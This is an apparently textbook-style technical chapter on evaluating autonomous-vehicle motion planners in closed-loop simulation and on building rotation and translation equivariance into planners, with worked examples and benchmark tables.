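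## Testing the planner in simulation that reacts to it

A car can drive badly even if its forecaster does well on all of these checks. The forecaster's score is an average over many road users in recorded traffic, but a crash may depend on a single forecast at a single moment. The score also doesn't measure the drift that can build up once the planner controls the car.

### How small errors accumulate

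Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide should stay in the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.8 metres free on each side. Let e be the car's sideways distance from the centre, and suppose it changes each second according to

next e = c × e + b

Here b is the new error that the planner makes every second, even when the car starts from the centre. The factor c describes how an existing offset changes. If c is below 1, the planner steers back towards the centre. If c is above 1, its plans get worse as the car moves away from the positions in the training data.

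Planner A makes only 5 centimetres of new error each second but has c = 1.3, while Planner B makes 15 centimetres and has c = 0.5.

| Offset after | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s | 7 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 0.05 m | 0.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.31 m | 0.45 m | 0.64 m | 0.88 m | 1.19 m |
| Planner B | 0.15 m | 0.23 m | 0.26 m | 0.28 m | 0.29 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |

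Planner A crosses the lane marking during the seventh second. Planner B settles at b/(1 − c), or 0.30 metres, and stays in its lane indefinitely. An open-loop test measures b and almost never c, so planner A appears three times as accurate as planner B.

Recent planners also rank differently in open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests sixteen planners built from textbook methods such as path search and numerical optimisation. The open-loop test used nuScenes recordings, and the closed-loop test used HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes, inserts other cars and renders what the ego vehicle's cameras would see. The planner with the smallest open-loop error, 0.735 metres, scored 34.9 out of 100 in closed loop. The best closed-loop planner scored 41.8 with an error of 0.871 metres,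 and one with an error of 1.341 metres scored 35.7. Across all sixteen, the rank correlation between low error and high driving score was only about 0.4, so open-loop error gave some information about closed-loop performance but did not identify the best planner.

### From nuPlan to interPlan

The nuPlan simulator starts from a recorded scene, and a controller moves the ego vehicle along the planner's path as closely as a simple vehicle model allows. Leaving the drivable area sets the score for that scene to zero, and a collision that is the ego vehicle's fault sets it to zero or halves it. If the ego vehicle avoids such failures, its score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, compliance with speed limits and comfort.

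The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) was the simple rule that did worse than UrbanDriver in nuPlan's open-loop test but better in closed loop. It sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between their speeds. When the simulated traffic reacted to the planner, IDM scored 0.76 and UrbanDriver scored 0.67. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this traffic also followed a version of IDM, which may have given the rule an unfair advantage. That cannot fully explain the result, because IDM also led when the traffic replayed recorded movements.

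A more elaborate rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, later scored 92 out of 100. It simulates several speeds and sideways offsets from the centre of the lane, then picks the best using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues took its near-perfect score as a sign that nuPlan mostly contains basic driving (*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, 2024).

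They built a harder test, interPlan, by adding obstacles, people and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types:

- a construction zone
- a crash site
- a pedestrian stepping into the road
- a parked vehicle that the car can pass within its lane
- a parked vehicle that forces it into the oncoming lane
- lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic, which count as three types

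In the lane-change scenarios, some other drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others react only once it has fully merged. The planners were trained only on ordinary nuPlan data.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary nuPlan scenes | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 31 |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | rules | 75 | 31 |
| DTPP | learned | 73 | 25 |
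| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 25 |
| GameFormer | learned | 75 | 11 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 10 |
| UrbanDriver | learned | 50 | 4 |

Seven of the eight planners scored zero at the crash sites. A zero can mean a collision, but a car that stops in front of an obstacle and never passes it also scores zero. PDM-Closed did this at the crash site, which is safe for a while but leaves the car blocking the road. PDM-Open, by contrast, passed a parked car in one scenario, but only because it had failed to follow the curve of its lane.

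The average scores hide similar problems. PDM-Closed never reached the required lane in the lane-change scenarios, yet it scored 62 in each type because it drove smoothly and hit nothing. The lane-change rule reached the goal lane in 52 per cent of attempts but avoided collisions in only 80 per cent. With pedestrians, PDM-Closed scored 48 and plain IDM scored 66, partly because PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead when comparing speeds. There are only ten scenarios of each type, so two or three runs can account for such differences, and the individual failures are more informative than the exact scores.

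### Where closed-loop results stand in 2026

Learned planners have since overtaken rule-based ones on nuPlan. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer++*, trained a planner without any human driving data. Copies of one network controlled all the vehicles in a simulator and learned from rewards for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly. In 96 hours they drove more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, and this driving included many of the near-misses and recoveries that recordings lack. The planner scored 94.19 on the ordinary nuPlan scenes and 70.87 on interPlan, compared with 92.28 and 63.66 for the best earlier planners trained by imitation.

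This is good evidence that closed-loop training reduces error accumulation. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar places, since the simulator used nuPlan's maps. The planner also received exact positions for the road and the other vehicles, which no camera can provide.

The interPlan scores are hard to compare between papers. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports a score of 52.90 for the Diffusion Planner, a network that turns random noise into a path step by step. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports 24.71 for a planner of the same name. One reason may be that the papers used different versions of the test, since *G2DP* (2026) describes interPlan as having 335 scenarios rather than 80. A team should therefore rerun an older planner alongside its own instead of copying its published score.

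Systems that work from camera images do much worse in closed loop. UniAD crashed in two thirds of Look's HUGSIM scenarios and scored 32.0 out of 100. A camera-based version of Xiong and colleagues' planner scored 54.8, while UniAD scored 24.4 on the same measure. The planner's training included 300,000 images rendered from the HUGSIM scenes used in the test, which may explain some of its lead.

Some benchmarks make planners look much better. NAVSIM simulates a single four-second plan in traffic that doesn't react, so errors have little time to build up. *PlanWAM* (2026) reports a score of 90.9 on NAVSIM's second version, above the human reference of 90.3. *DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues) reports 93.5 on the first version but a success rate of only 60 per cent on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes. The two benchmarks use different data and simulators, so the gap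 is only a rough guide to how much harder closed-loop driving is. Even so, a planner that beats the human reference on NAVSIM has not been shown to drive better than a person.

### Choosing the simulated traffic

Closed-loop scores also depend on how the other road users behave. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with a network trained on recorded driving and retested the same planners. The network controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, and the rest replay their recordings. These are the scores on a set of difficult scenes:

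| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | rules with learned adjustments | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM | rules | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel | learned | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| UrbanDriver | learned | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Recorded human drive | human | 68.8 | 85.9 |

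PDM-Closed dropped from second to fourth, and the Diffusion Planner moved into first. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed still beat the Diffusion Planner, 90.6 to 88.5, so the type of traffic mattered most in scenes with more interaction.

Peng and colleagues consider the learned traffic fairer. It is more realistic by several of their measures, but it may favour learned planners just as IDM traffic favoured IDM. The traffic network and most of the learned planners imitate recorded human driving, so each may behave much like the driving the other was trained on. A ranking that holds in both kinds of traffic is more trustworthy than one that holds in only one.

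Each way of simulating traffic distorts the results differently. Log replay moves other road users exactly as recorded, which is realistic only until the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. If the human driver pulled away and the planner waits, the car behind may drive into it. A cluster of rear-end collisions soon after the two paths separate may therefore come from the replay rather than the planner. nuPlan replays pedestrians and cyclists even when its vehicles react to the planner, and Hallgarten and colleagues found that this led to odd collisions with people who kept walking as recorded.

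Rule-based traffic reacts only in the ways someone has programmed. IDM vehicles follow the centre of their lane and respond to whatever is ahead. They ignore a car in the next lane even when the two lanes are about to merge, so the traffic, rather than the planner, may cause collisions at merges. Another sign of poor realism is in the last row of the table, where a drive that was safe in reality scored only 68.8 among IDM vehicles. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because the recorded drive could not adapt when the traffic around it changed.

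Simulated vehicles controlled by a learned model can accumulate errors, as the planner can. Peng and colleagues tested one earlier model in which 10.2 per cent of vehicles left the road and the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 8.9 per cent. Their own model reduced these figures to 4.8 and 1.5 per cent, close to the 4.4 and 1.5 per cent under log replay. Such faults are likely to increase towards the end of a run or after the ego vehicle does something unusual.

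A generative world model produces the scene itself, often including the camera images, from a description and the planner's actions. It can create situations that nobody has recorded, but it may also leave out a cyclist included in the description or generate a road that leads nowhere. The planner may then fail because of flaws in the images rather than because of the traffic.

Running a deliberately bad planner is an easy way to check any of these simulators. In HUGSIM's hardest scenarios, some cars hit the ego vehicle whatever it does. Xiong and colleagues found that a planner that accelerated straight ahead and never reacted scored 22.7 there, higher than any planner that did react. Low scores in those scenarios are therefore weak evidence of bad driving. A simulator can also be too lenient. Look notes that HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may have helped planners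 that swerve around parked cars.

### Deciding whether a generated test counts

A learned simulator, like a learned planner, can be out of distribution in rare situations because it has the fewest training examples of them. Testers use the simulator to create these situations, so a collision might result from a flaw in the planner or from an error in the simulation.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a way of keeping account of this. For each planner and type of scenario, the tester records which conditions the test requested, which of them occurred in the simulation, and which occurred in a run that was plausible and not a duplicate. Only the last group counts as valid coverage:

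valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence / all requested conditions

Suppose a team requests 20 combinations of weather and manoeuvre and runs a simulation for each. The simulator produces 16 of them, but four of those appear only in runs with impossible motion, so valid coverage is 12/20, or 60 per cent. If a request for a pedestrian at night in the rain produces a car in daylight, the run does not count towards the requested condition, even if the planner crashes.

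Cui and colleagues applied their labels to 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, mostly hard braking and collisions. They classed 230 as valid failures of the driving system and 299 as valid dangerous situations. The other 690, or 57 per cent, were artefacts of the simulation, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the digital map.

The choice of which events to keep strongly affects how many are valid failures. Selecting 100 events purely to maximise coverage produced 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. The paper's own rule, which also rewards danger and realism and penalises artefacts, selected 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with only slightly lower coverage. This result partly follows from the method, since the rule penalises the artefacts that the comparison counts. It shows that the accounting works if the labels are right, but labelling is the hard part. In a check of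 141 events, the artefact labels held up completely, but the labels as a whole agreed in only 41 per cent of cases, mainly because of disputes about duplicates, so a count of distinct failures is less reliable than a count of artefacts.

They also tried the method on DriveArena, a simulator that combines a traffic model with generated camera images. They requested 360 runs with two planners and six descriptions, such as rain at dusk or fog with cyclists. The simulator completed 304 and produced only partial records for the other 56. It completed 174 of the 180 five-second runs, but only 130 of the 180 runs planned for 7.5 seconds. In one group of 15 runs, the planner never responded, yet a count of requested runs would include all 15 as tests. They did not assess how realistic the images were, so even the completed runs are not yet evidence about safety.

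Cui and colleagues propose that testing of a scenario type can end when the most recent runs add little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, artefacts are rare and no required condition is missing. This is a sensible rule for allocating a simulation budget. But if the simulator never produces a cyclist who swerves, the results will level off without the planner being tested on that case, just as importance sampling misses a region that the test programme never samples.

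### Tracing a failed run

When a planner fails a test, the simulator is the first thing to check, because a fault there makes the rest of the investigation pointless. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 nuPlan runs in which PDM-Closed scored below 60 per cent.

| What they found | Runs |
|---|---|
| The car started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in front of the car | 7 |
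| IDM vehicles drove dangerously, for example through a red light | 8 |
| The planner made a basic error, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| The car hit a pedestrian who was replaying a recording | 6 |
| The car collided with IDM traffic at a merge | 4 |

The simulation therefore caused the low score in at least 28 of the 51 runs. The number may be higher, since the pedestrian and merge collisions both involve known weaknesses of the simulated traffic.

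If the simulation looks sound, the team can restart it a few seconds before the failure and change one part at a time. In one rerun, the team replaces the forecasts with the paths the other vehicles went on to take. In another, it keeps the original forecasts and uses a different planner.

| With the true paths | With another planner | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | forecaster |
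| fails | passes | planner |
| passes | passes | forecaster and planner together; improving either could prevent the failure |
| fails | fails | perception, a missed simulator fault, or a situation that had become unavoidable |

The other vehicles' recorded paths are exact under log replay but only approximate in simulation where traffic reacts, because those vehicles may move differently once the ego vehicle departs from its own recorded path.

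To change only the planner, Look kept UniAD's perception and forecasts fixed and substituted its best textbook planner. UniAD's own planner had hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, the textbook planner also hit a car, and the cause remains unclear. Look did not rerun these 131 with the simulator's exact vehicle positions, which would have helped separate perception errors from planning errors.

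Even the 31 should be interpreted with some care, because changing the planner also changes when the car arrives. The textbook planner started more slowly, reaching 2.2 metres per second after the first second, compared with 3.5 for UniAD's, so it may sometimes have avoided a crash by arriving after the danger had passed. That is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the improvement was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds. The textbook planner brought no improvement when other cars steered straight at the ego vehicle, because UniAD did not forecast the turn. Restarting the simulation shortly before the failure and repeating the run with slightly different timing reduces the role of luck.

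### Faults found inside a planning module

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning module of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The planner is largely hand-written. It classifies the situation, for example as lane following or a stop sign, and then runs the steps programmed for that situation. The researchers read the code to find 80 possible transitions between situations and tested 30 of them, each with one other vehicle nearby. A search program varied that vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre to make the planner drive worse.

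Researchers ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes using the planner's internal messages. In at least 407 cases, the car hit nothing but got stuck or failed to complete its task, so checking only for collisions would have missed them.

Some failures had very small causes. In one case, the planner did not change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and its limit was 3.80, and it gave no warning that it could not reach its destination. In another, the car recalculated its route just after its front had crossed the line at a stop sign. The software then no longer recognised the stop-sign situation, so it never removed the virtual wall it had placed in front of the car, and the car stayed there. A third case ended in a collision with a stationary vehicle. The perception software detected the vehicle reliably only from about 20 metres,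 but that was enough room, since the car needed about 6.5 metres to stop. The planner did not brake hard enough because its path optimisation gave too much weight to comfort.

Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects. The tests had executed 84 per cent of the functions they measured and 63 per cent of the decision branches. In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found 40 per cent as many distinct faults as the full method. A team with a learned planner can search in the same way for the same kinds of failure, but it has no list of transitions in the code to start from, so it has to take them from recorded driving or from the description of the operating domain.

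## Building rotation and translation symmetry into the planner

A planner that passes a closed-loop test at one junction may still fail at an identical junction that faces another way. Designers can rule out this kind of failure by making the planner equivariant.

### Checking the condition by hand

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, write the condition as

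f(g·x) = g·f(x)

In planning, x is the scene, f is the planner and g is any combination of a rotation and a shift of the plane. The set of all such combinations is called SE(2). The left side of the equation is the plan for the moved scene, and the right side is the original plan moved in the same way.

A toy planner could follow the car ahead by moving a quarter of the way towards it. Suppose the ego vehicle is at (4, 2) and the other car is at (24, 6), in metres east and north of a fixed point. The difference between them is (20, 4), and a quarter of that is (5, 1), so the plan ends at (9, 3).

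Turning the scene 90 degrees anticlockwise sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The ego vehicle is now at (−2, 4) and the other car at (−6, 24). A quarter of the difference is (−1, 5), so the plan ends at (−3, 9). Turning the original endpoint, (9, 3), also gives (−3, 9), so the condition holds. Moving the turned scene 100 metres east adds 100 to the first coordinate of both cars and of the endpoint, so the condition holds for that shift too.

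Many ordinary networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and this can break the condition. If the toy planner applies ReLU to the difference between the cars' positions, nothing changes in the original scene, because 20 and 4 are both positive. In the turned scene, (−4, 20) becomes (0, 20), and the plan ends at (−2, 9), a metre from where it should.

Some quantities, such as the distance between two cars or a command to brake gently, should stay the same when the scene rotates. This property is called invariance. Equivariant planners usually work with both invariant quantities and quantities that rotate with the scene.

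### Four ways to obtain the symmetry

The simplest way to build in symmetry is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each scene. This adds nothing to the planner's running time, but the network becomes only approximately symmetric, because training reduces the differences between its outputs in different orientations without eliminating them. A bigger network may not help much. In the small two- and three-dimensional tasks in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), ordinary networks stayed about a million times further from exact symmetry than a network with symmetric layers, even with 313 times the parameters and 16 times the data.

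A second option is to move every scene into a standard position before the network receives it, and to move the plan back afterwards. Many planners put the ego vehicle at the origin, facing along the x-axis. BridgeFlow, a motion planner for robots by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses the start and the goal of the journey instead. It moves each point p to

R(−θ)(p − s)

where s is the start, θ is the direction from start to goal, and R(−θ) is a rotation by −θ. The start is then at the origin and the goal on the x-axis. If someone turns the whole task by an angle α and shifts it by d, the direction of the goal becomes θ + α, and the same step gives

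R(−θ − α)((R(α)p + d) − (R(α)s + d)) = R(−θ)(p − s)

The network receives the same inputs as before and returns the same output, which the final step rotates by θ + α instead of θ. This method works with any network and takes little extra time.

Zhou and colleagues tested BridgeFlow on a point moving among dense obstacles. On tasks from its training environments, 81 per cent of its candidate paths reached the goal without a collision. After the tasks were randomly rotated and shifted, 75 per cent did. Of two planners without built-in symmetry, one fell from 42 to about 6 per cent and the other from 61 to about 5. An exactly symmetric method should do equally well on both sets of tasks, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain the drop from 81 to 75. If the obstacle map is stored as a grid, rounding may be one cause, because a grid can't be rotated exactly by an arbitrary angle. On new obstacle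 layouts, only 39 per cent of BridgeFlow's paths were valid, so the symmetry helped much less with new layouts than with rotated and shifted ones.

A standard position also has to be computed accurately. Suppose a car creeps forward at 1 metre per second, and its software calculates the heading from two positions a tenth of a second apart, each accurate to 5 centimetres. The car has moved 10 centimetres, but the sideways error can also be 10 centimetres, which would make the heading wrong by 45 degrees. Gyroscopes and filtering reduce such errors, but any remaining error rotates the whole scene before the network receives it.

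The network can avoid a common frame by describing every element of the scene as seen from every other, for example "20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left". These relative positions don't change when the whole scene turns. QCNet, whose error doubled when it moved from Waymo's data to Argoverse 2, takes a similar approach. The drawback is that the computation grows with the square of the number of elements. Going from 100 road users and lane segments to 200 raises the number of pairs from 10,000 to 40,000.

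Finally, designers can restrict every layer of the network to operations that satisfy the condition. Rotating the scene then rotates each layer's output, so the whole network is symmetric whatever its trained weights are. PEP and DriveGATr both use such layers.

### One layer of PEP

PEP builds on *EqMotion* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a forecaster used for particles, molecules, human skeletons and pedestrians. EqMotion keeps two descriptions of each moving object. One is a set of points that rotate and shift with the scene. The other is a list of invariant numbers, computed from speeds and changes of direction, that help determine how strongly the points influence one another.

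Hagedorn, Milich and Condurache (2024), in *Pioneering SE(2)-Equivariant Trajectory Planning for Automated Driving*, turned this forecaster into a planner by adding the ego vehicle's intended route. PEP represents the ego vehicle's recent motion as a matrix G with 64 rows, each holding the x and y coordinates of one point. The route is a matrix L of the same size. A layer called route attraction pulls the ego vehicle's points towards the route:

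new G = G + W(L − G)

W is a matrix of trained weights. It mixes the 64 points with one another but treats x and y identically, whereas a rotation R mixes x and y within each point. The order of the two operations therefore makes no difference. If the scene is turned by R and shifted by t, the layer gives

GR + t + W((LR + t) − (GR + t))
= GR + t + W(L − G)R
= (G + W(L − G))R + t

The last line is the original result, turned and shifted. The shift cancels inside the brackets because it moves the route and the car equally. With a single point and W = 1/4, this layer is the toy planner, except that it uses a point on the route instead of the car ahead. The proof only works if the layer has no constant term. Ordinary layers usually add a trained constant to each output, which would not turn with the scene.

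A network made only of such layers could represent very little, and adding ReLU would break the symmetry. EqMotion and PEP instead compute two vectors, q and k, from the points. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, the layer keeps q. Otherwise, it removes the part of q that lies along k. For q = (3, 4) and k = (0, −1), the result is (3, 0). Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives q = (−4, 3) and k = (1, 0), and the result is then (0, 3), which is (3, 0) rotated by 90 degrees.

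PEP applies these updates four times and then produces six possible futures for all the vehicles together. It scores each future and takes the ego vehicle's path from the best one as the plan. The scores must be invariant to rotation and translation, but under the published formula they are not. PEP produces an extra 2D point for each future, and the score is the average of that point's two coordinates. A point at (4, 2) scores 3, but a half turn about the origin moves it to (−4, −2), which scores −3. A half turn would therefore reverse the ranking, and PEP would choose the future it had ranked last. Hagedorn and colleagues did not observe this in their tests, so their code probably differs from the formula.

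EqDrive (Wang and Chen, 2023), a road-vehicle forecaster that also builds on EqMotion, has a similar gap. Ordinary networks process the map coordinates and assign the probabilities, so only the part in between is symmetric. A team that wants exact symmetry has to check every step from the input to the final choice.

### What PEP's experiment showed

Hagedorn and colleagues trained PEP on 471 nuScenes scenes and tested it on 136, all with several vehicles. PEP planned the next 3 seconds from 1.5 seconds of past motion and the route the driver was meant to follow, without a map. The test was open-loop, but they also checked whether the plan would have hit anything in the recording.

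| Planner | Error at 3 s | Average error | Collisions at 3 s | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP | 0.32 m | 0.28 m | 0.43% | 0.37% |
| AD-MLP (best version) | 0.41 m | 0.29 m | 0.24% | 0.19% |
| VAD-Base | 0.60 m | 0.37 m | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| UniAD | 1.65 m | 1.03 m | 0.71% | 0.31% |

PEP came closest to the human path, but AD-MLP and VAD-Base had fewer collisions. The paper reports PEP's improvement over a rival planner at 3 seconds as 20.6 per cent in the abstract and 28.1 per cent in the text. The larger figure divides the 0.09-metre difference in error by PEP's own error. The usual method is to divide by the rival's error, which gives 22 per cent from the rounded values in the table, consistent with the abstract.

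Even the smaller figure is hard to interpret. The competing planners' results come from other papers, and PEP used only 607 of the 1,000 nuScenes scenes, so the test scenes may differ. UniAD and VAD also had to detect the other vehicles in camera images, while PEP received their positions.

The researchers then removed parts of PEP and retrained it. Without the part of the training that rewards good forecasts of other vehicles, the error at 3 seconds rose only from 0.32 to 0.35 metres. Without the route it rose to 1.71 metres, and without equivariance to 2.81 metres. To remove equivariance, the researchers only stopped subtracting the average position of all the vehicles at the start and adding it back afterwards. That breaks the symmetry under shifts but leaves the symmetry under rotations intact, since the first layer still treats x and y identically. The experiment therefore shows that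 PEP needs centred coordinates, which any planner can have by measuring positions from the ego vehicle, but it doesn't show how much rotational symmetry contributes.

In a separate test, Hagedorn and colleagues rotated the past motion and the route by every whole number of degrees from 1 to 359, ran PEP, rotated its plan back and compared it with the plan from the unrotated input. The two plans matched except for rounding errors, and adding random shifts made no difference. AD-MLP's plans changed with the angle, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because AD-MLP is designed for coordinates centred on the ego vehicle. Running its usual centring after the rotation would have restored its original input.

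This is a good test of whether the code has the intended symmetry, and it takes only 360 runs per scene. It does not measure how good the plans are, because a planner that always keeps the car still would also pass.

### How DriveGATr avoids the cost of pairs

Xu, Chen and colleagues designed DriveGATr to achieve exact symmetry without a separate calculation for every pair of elements (*Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling*, 2026). They built it to simulate traffic by choosing each road user's next movement. They expect it to suit planning too, but have not tested it there.

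The planner is a transformer, a type of network that combines information from different elements of the scene through a step called attention. For each element, the network computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To determine how much information from element B to use in updating element A, it multiplies each number in A's query by the matching number in B's key and adds the results to get a dot product. In a symmetric network, this dot product must stay the same when the whole scene rotates or shifts.

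DriveGATr first encodes the position and heading of each road user and lane segment as a multivector of eight numbers. Three hold the position as (x, y, 1). Another three are the coefficients a, b and c of the line ax + by + c = 0, which runs through that position in the direction of travel. The remaining two are reserved for intermediate results. Invariant quantities such as speed, size and lane width go into a separate list.

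For headings, an ordinary dot product is already enough. If each line's a and b are scaled to unit length, multiplying the matching coefficients of two lines and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between the lines, which no rotation or shift of the scene can change. Positions are harder, because x and y depend on where the origin is. DriveGATr uses the fact that the squared distance between two points p and q can be split into two lists:

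−|p − q|² = (1, |p|², p₁, p₂) · (−|q|², −1, 2q₁, 2q₂)

The first list depends only on p and the second only on q, so the planner can compute each element's lists once, without using data from any other element. For the two cars in the toy example, the lists are (1, 20, 4, 2) and (−612, −1, 48, 12), and their dot product is −612 − 20 + 192 + 24 = −416. This is the negative of the squared distance between the cars, which are 20 metres apart in one direction and 4 in the other (20² + 4² = 416). After the quarter turn, the lists are (1, 20, −2, 4) and (−612, −1, −12, 48), and the dot product is still −416.

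DriveGATr joins the headings, distances and invariant quantities into one long query and one long key, which standard attention software can process. The software still compares every pair, but each comparison is a single dot product. The older pairwise method runs a small additional network for each pair and has to keep the results in memory.

The other layers combine multivectors only in ways that commute with rotations and shifts. They include terms that break mirror symmetry, because a mirrored street has its traffic on the wrong side. In addition to rotation and shift symmetry, EqMotion's layers have mirror symmetry, which can be a handicap. If the scene ahead is identical on the left and right, such a network can only plan to go straight, since swerving to either side would break the symmetry.

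At the end, DriveGATr converts each road user's multivectors into that road user's own frame and picks one of 2,048 possible movements, such as speeding up while turning slightly left. Rotating or shifting the whole scene doesn't change this choice. The movement is applied from the road user's current position, so the resulting path rotates and shifts with the scene.

Xu, Chen and colleagues compared DriveGATr with three transformers of about the same size, 3 million parameters. They gave each model one second of recorded Waymo traffic and had it simulate the next eight seconds, 32 times per scene. A realism score measured how closely the simulated traffic matched real traffic in its motion, interactions and use of the road.

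| Model | Symmetry | Realism (higher is better) | minADE | Training memory | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with rotated copies | approximate | 0.726 | 1.67 m | 3.3 GB | 43 ms |
| Transformer with DRoPE | exact for shifts only | 0.721 | 1.92 m | 5.1 GB | 46 ms |
| Transformer with pairwise positions | exact | 0.725 | 1.75 m | 15.2 GB | 82 ms |
| DriveGATr | exact | 0.762 | 1.42 m | 6.4 GB | 58 ms |

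DriveGATr used less than half the memory of the pairwise model and ran about 30 per cent faster, but it was slower than the ordinary transformer. Its realism was clearly better than the other three models'. Exact symmetry alone can't explain this, because the pairwise model was also exactly symmetric and scored no better on realism than the transformer trained on rotated copies.

DriveGATr scored higher partly because it could use more of the scene. To fit the pairwise model into memory, the researchers limited each road user to its eight nearest neighbours and four map elements, while DriveGATr used the whole scene. When they limited DriveGATr to four map elements too, its score on a small part of the test data fell from 0.762 to 0.748, still well above the pairwise model's 0.725. The rest of the advantage may come from DriveGATr's geometric features, such as the distance term.

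Larger models that use pairwise positions remain slightly ahead. SMART, with 7 million parameters, scored 0.768, and further closed-loop training raised its score to 0.771. A DriveGATr with 30 million parameters scored 0.764.

To test the symmetry itself, the researchers rotated a scene by 90 degrees, moved it 100 metres forward and ran the simulation again, always using each model's highest-rated movement. DriveGATr's paths matched the originals throughout, while those of the ordinary transformer and the DRoPE model changed considerably. The paper shows this only in overlaid drawings of a few scenes, without measured distances. The test is still more demanding than PEP's, because each simulated step depends on the previous ones, so small differences could have grown over the eight seconds.

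### Stable output

Stable output is the best supported of the benefits that researchers claim for equivariance, since it follows from a proof and the tests of PEP and DriveGATr are consistent with it. In practice, rounding can still cause an occasional jump. If two candidate plans have almost equal scores, an error in the seventh digit may change which one the planner selects, putting the car on a noticeably different path. DriveGATr reduces rounding errors by measuring coordinates from the ego vehicle's initial position, although in theory any origin would work.

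Stability also covers only changes that affect the whole scene equally. If the car's estimate of its own position is half a metre off, the lanes from a stored map shift relative to the vehicles its sensors detect. The planner then receives a different arrangement of road and traffic, and the proof doesn't apply.

### Less training data

Xu, Tan and colleagues report that EqMotion trained on 5 per cent of the data performed about as well as other methods trained on all of it. For driving, Xu, Chen and colleagues trained their models on 1 to 100 per cent of the Waymo data and found that those with more built-in structure generally learned more from the same number of scenes.

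Augmentation can provide much of the same benefit. Brehmer and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and GATr, the three-dimensional network on which DriveGATr is based, to predict how rigid objects move and collide. With little data, GATr was far more accurate, but training the transformer on rotated and shifted copies closed the gap if it made thousands of passes through the data. A team can therefore often choose between designing symmetric layers and training an ordinary network for longer on augmented data.

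The advantage of built-in symmetry also tends to shrink as the dataset grows. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, measured this for image classification with networks symmetric under quarter turns. Across nine datasets, the gain in accuracy over an ordinary network followed the line

gain in percentage points = 52.74 − 9.72 × log₁₀(number of training images)

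This gives about 14 points with 10,000 images, 4 points with 100,000 and none at about 267,000. When both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, the ordinary one scored 2.8 points higher on average. These numbers can't be transferred to driving, where the inputs are lists of positions and rotations can be by any angle. But they suggest that a company with millions of recorded scenes would gain less than a research group with a few thousand.

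Rare manoeuvres may be an exception, because even a huge dataset contains few examples of them, and symmetry would let the network apply what it learns from each example in every orientation. None of these studies tested this possibility.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes results in which augmentation was more accurate with little data, while built-in symmetry improved faster as data was added. This is the reverse of what Hölzl and colleagues found. The tutorial advises against a rule of always or never enforcing equivariance.

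### Better accuracy

More computing power does not seem to erase the advantage as quickly as more data does. When Brehmer and colleagues supplied practically unlimited data and increased the training computation a thousandfold, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, GATr's error stayed lower by a factor of about 2. The curves they fitted to the results are

ordinary transformer: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

GATr: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

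where C is the number of operations. By these formulas the ratio narrows slightly, from 2.3 to 1.8, but the difference between the two exponents is within the statistical uncertainty. The measure is squared error, so a factor of 2 corresponds to distances about 30 per cent shorter.

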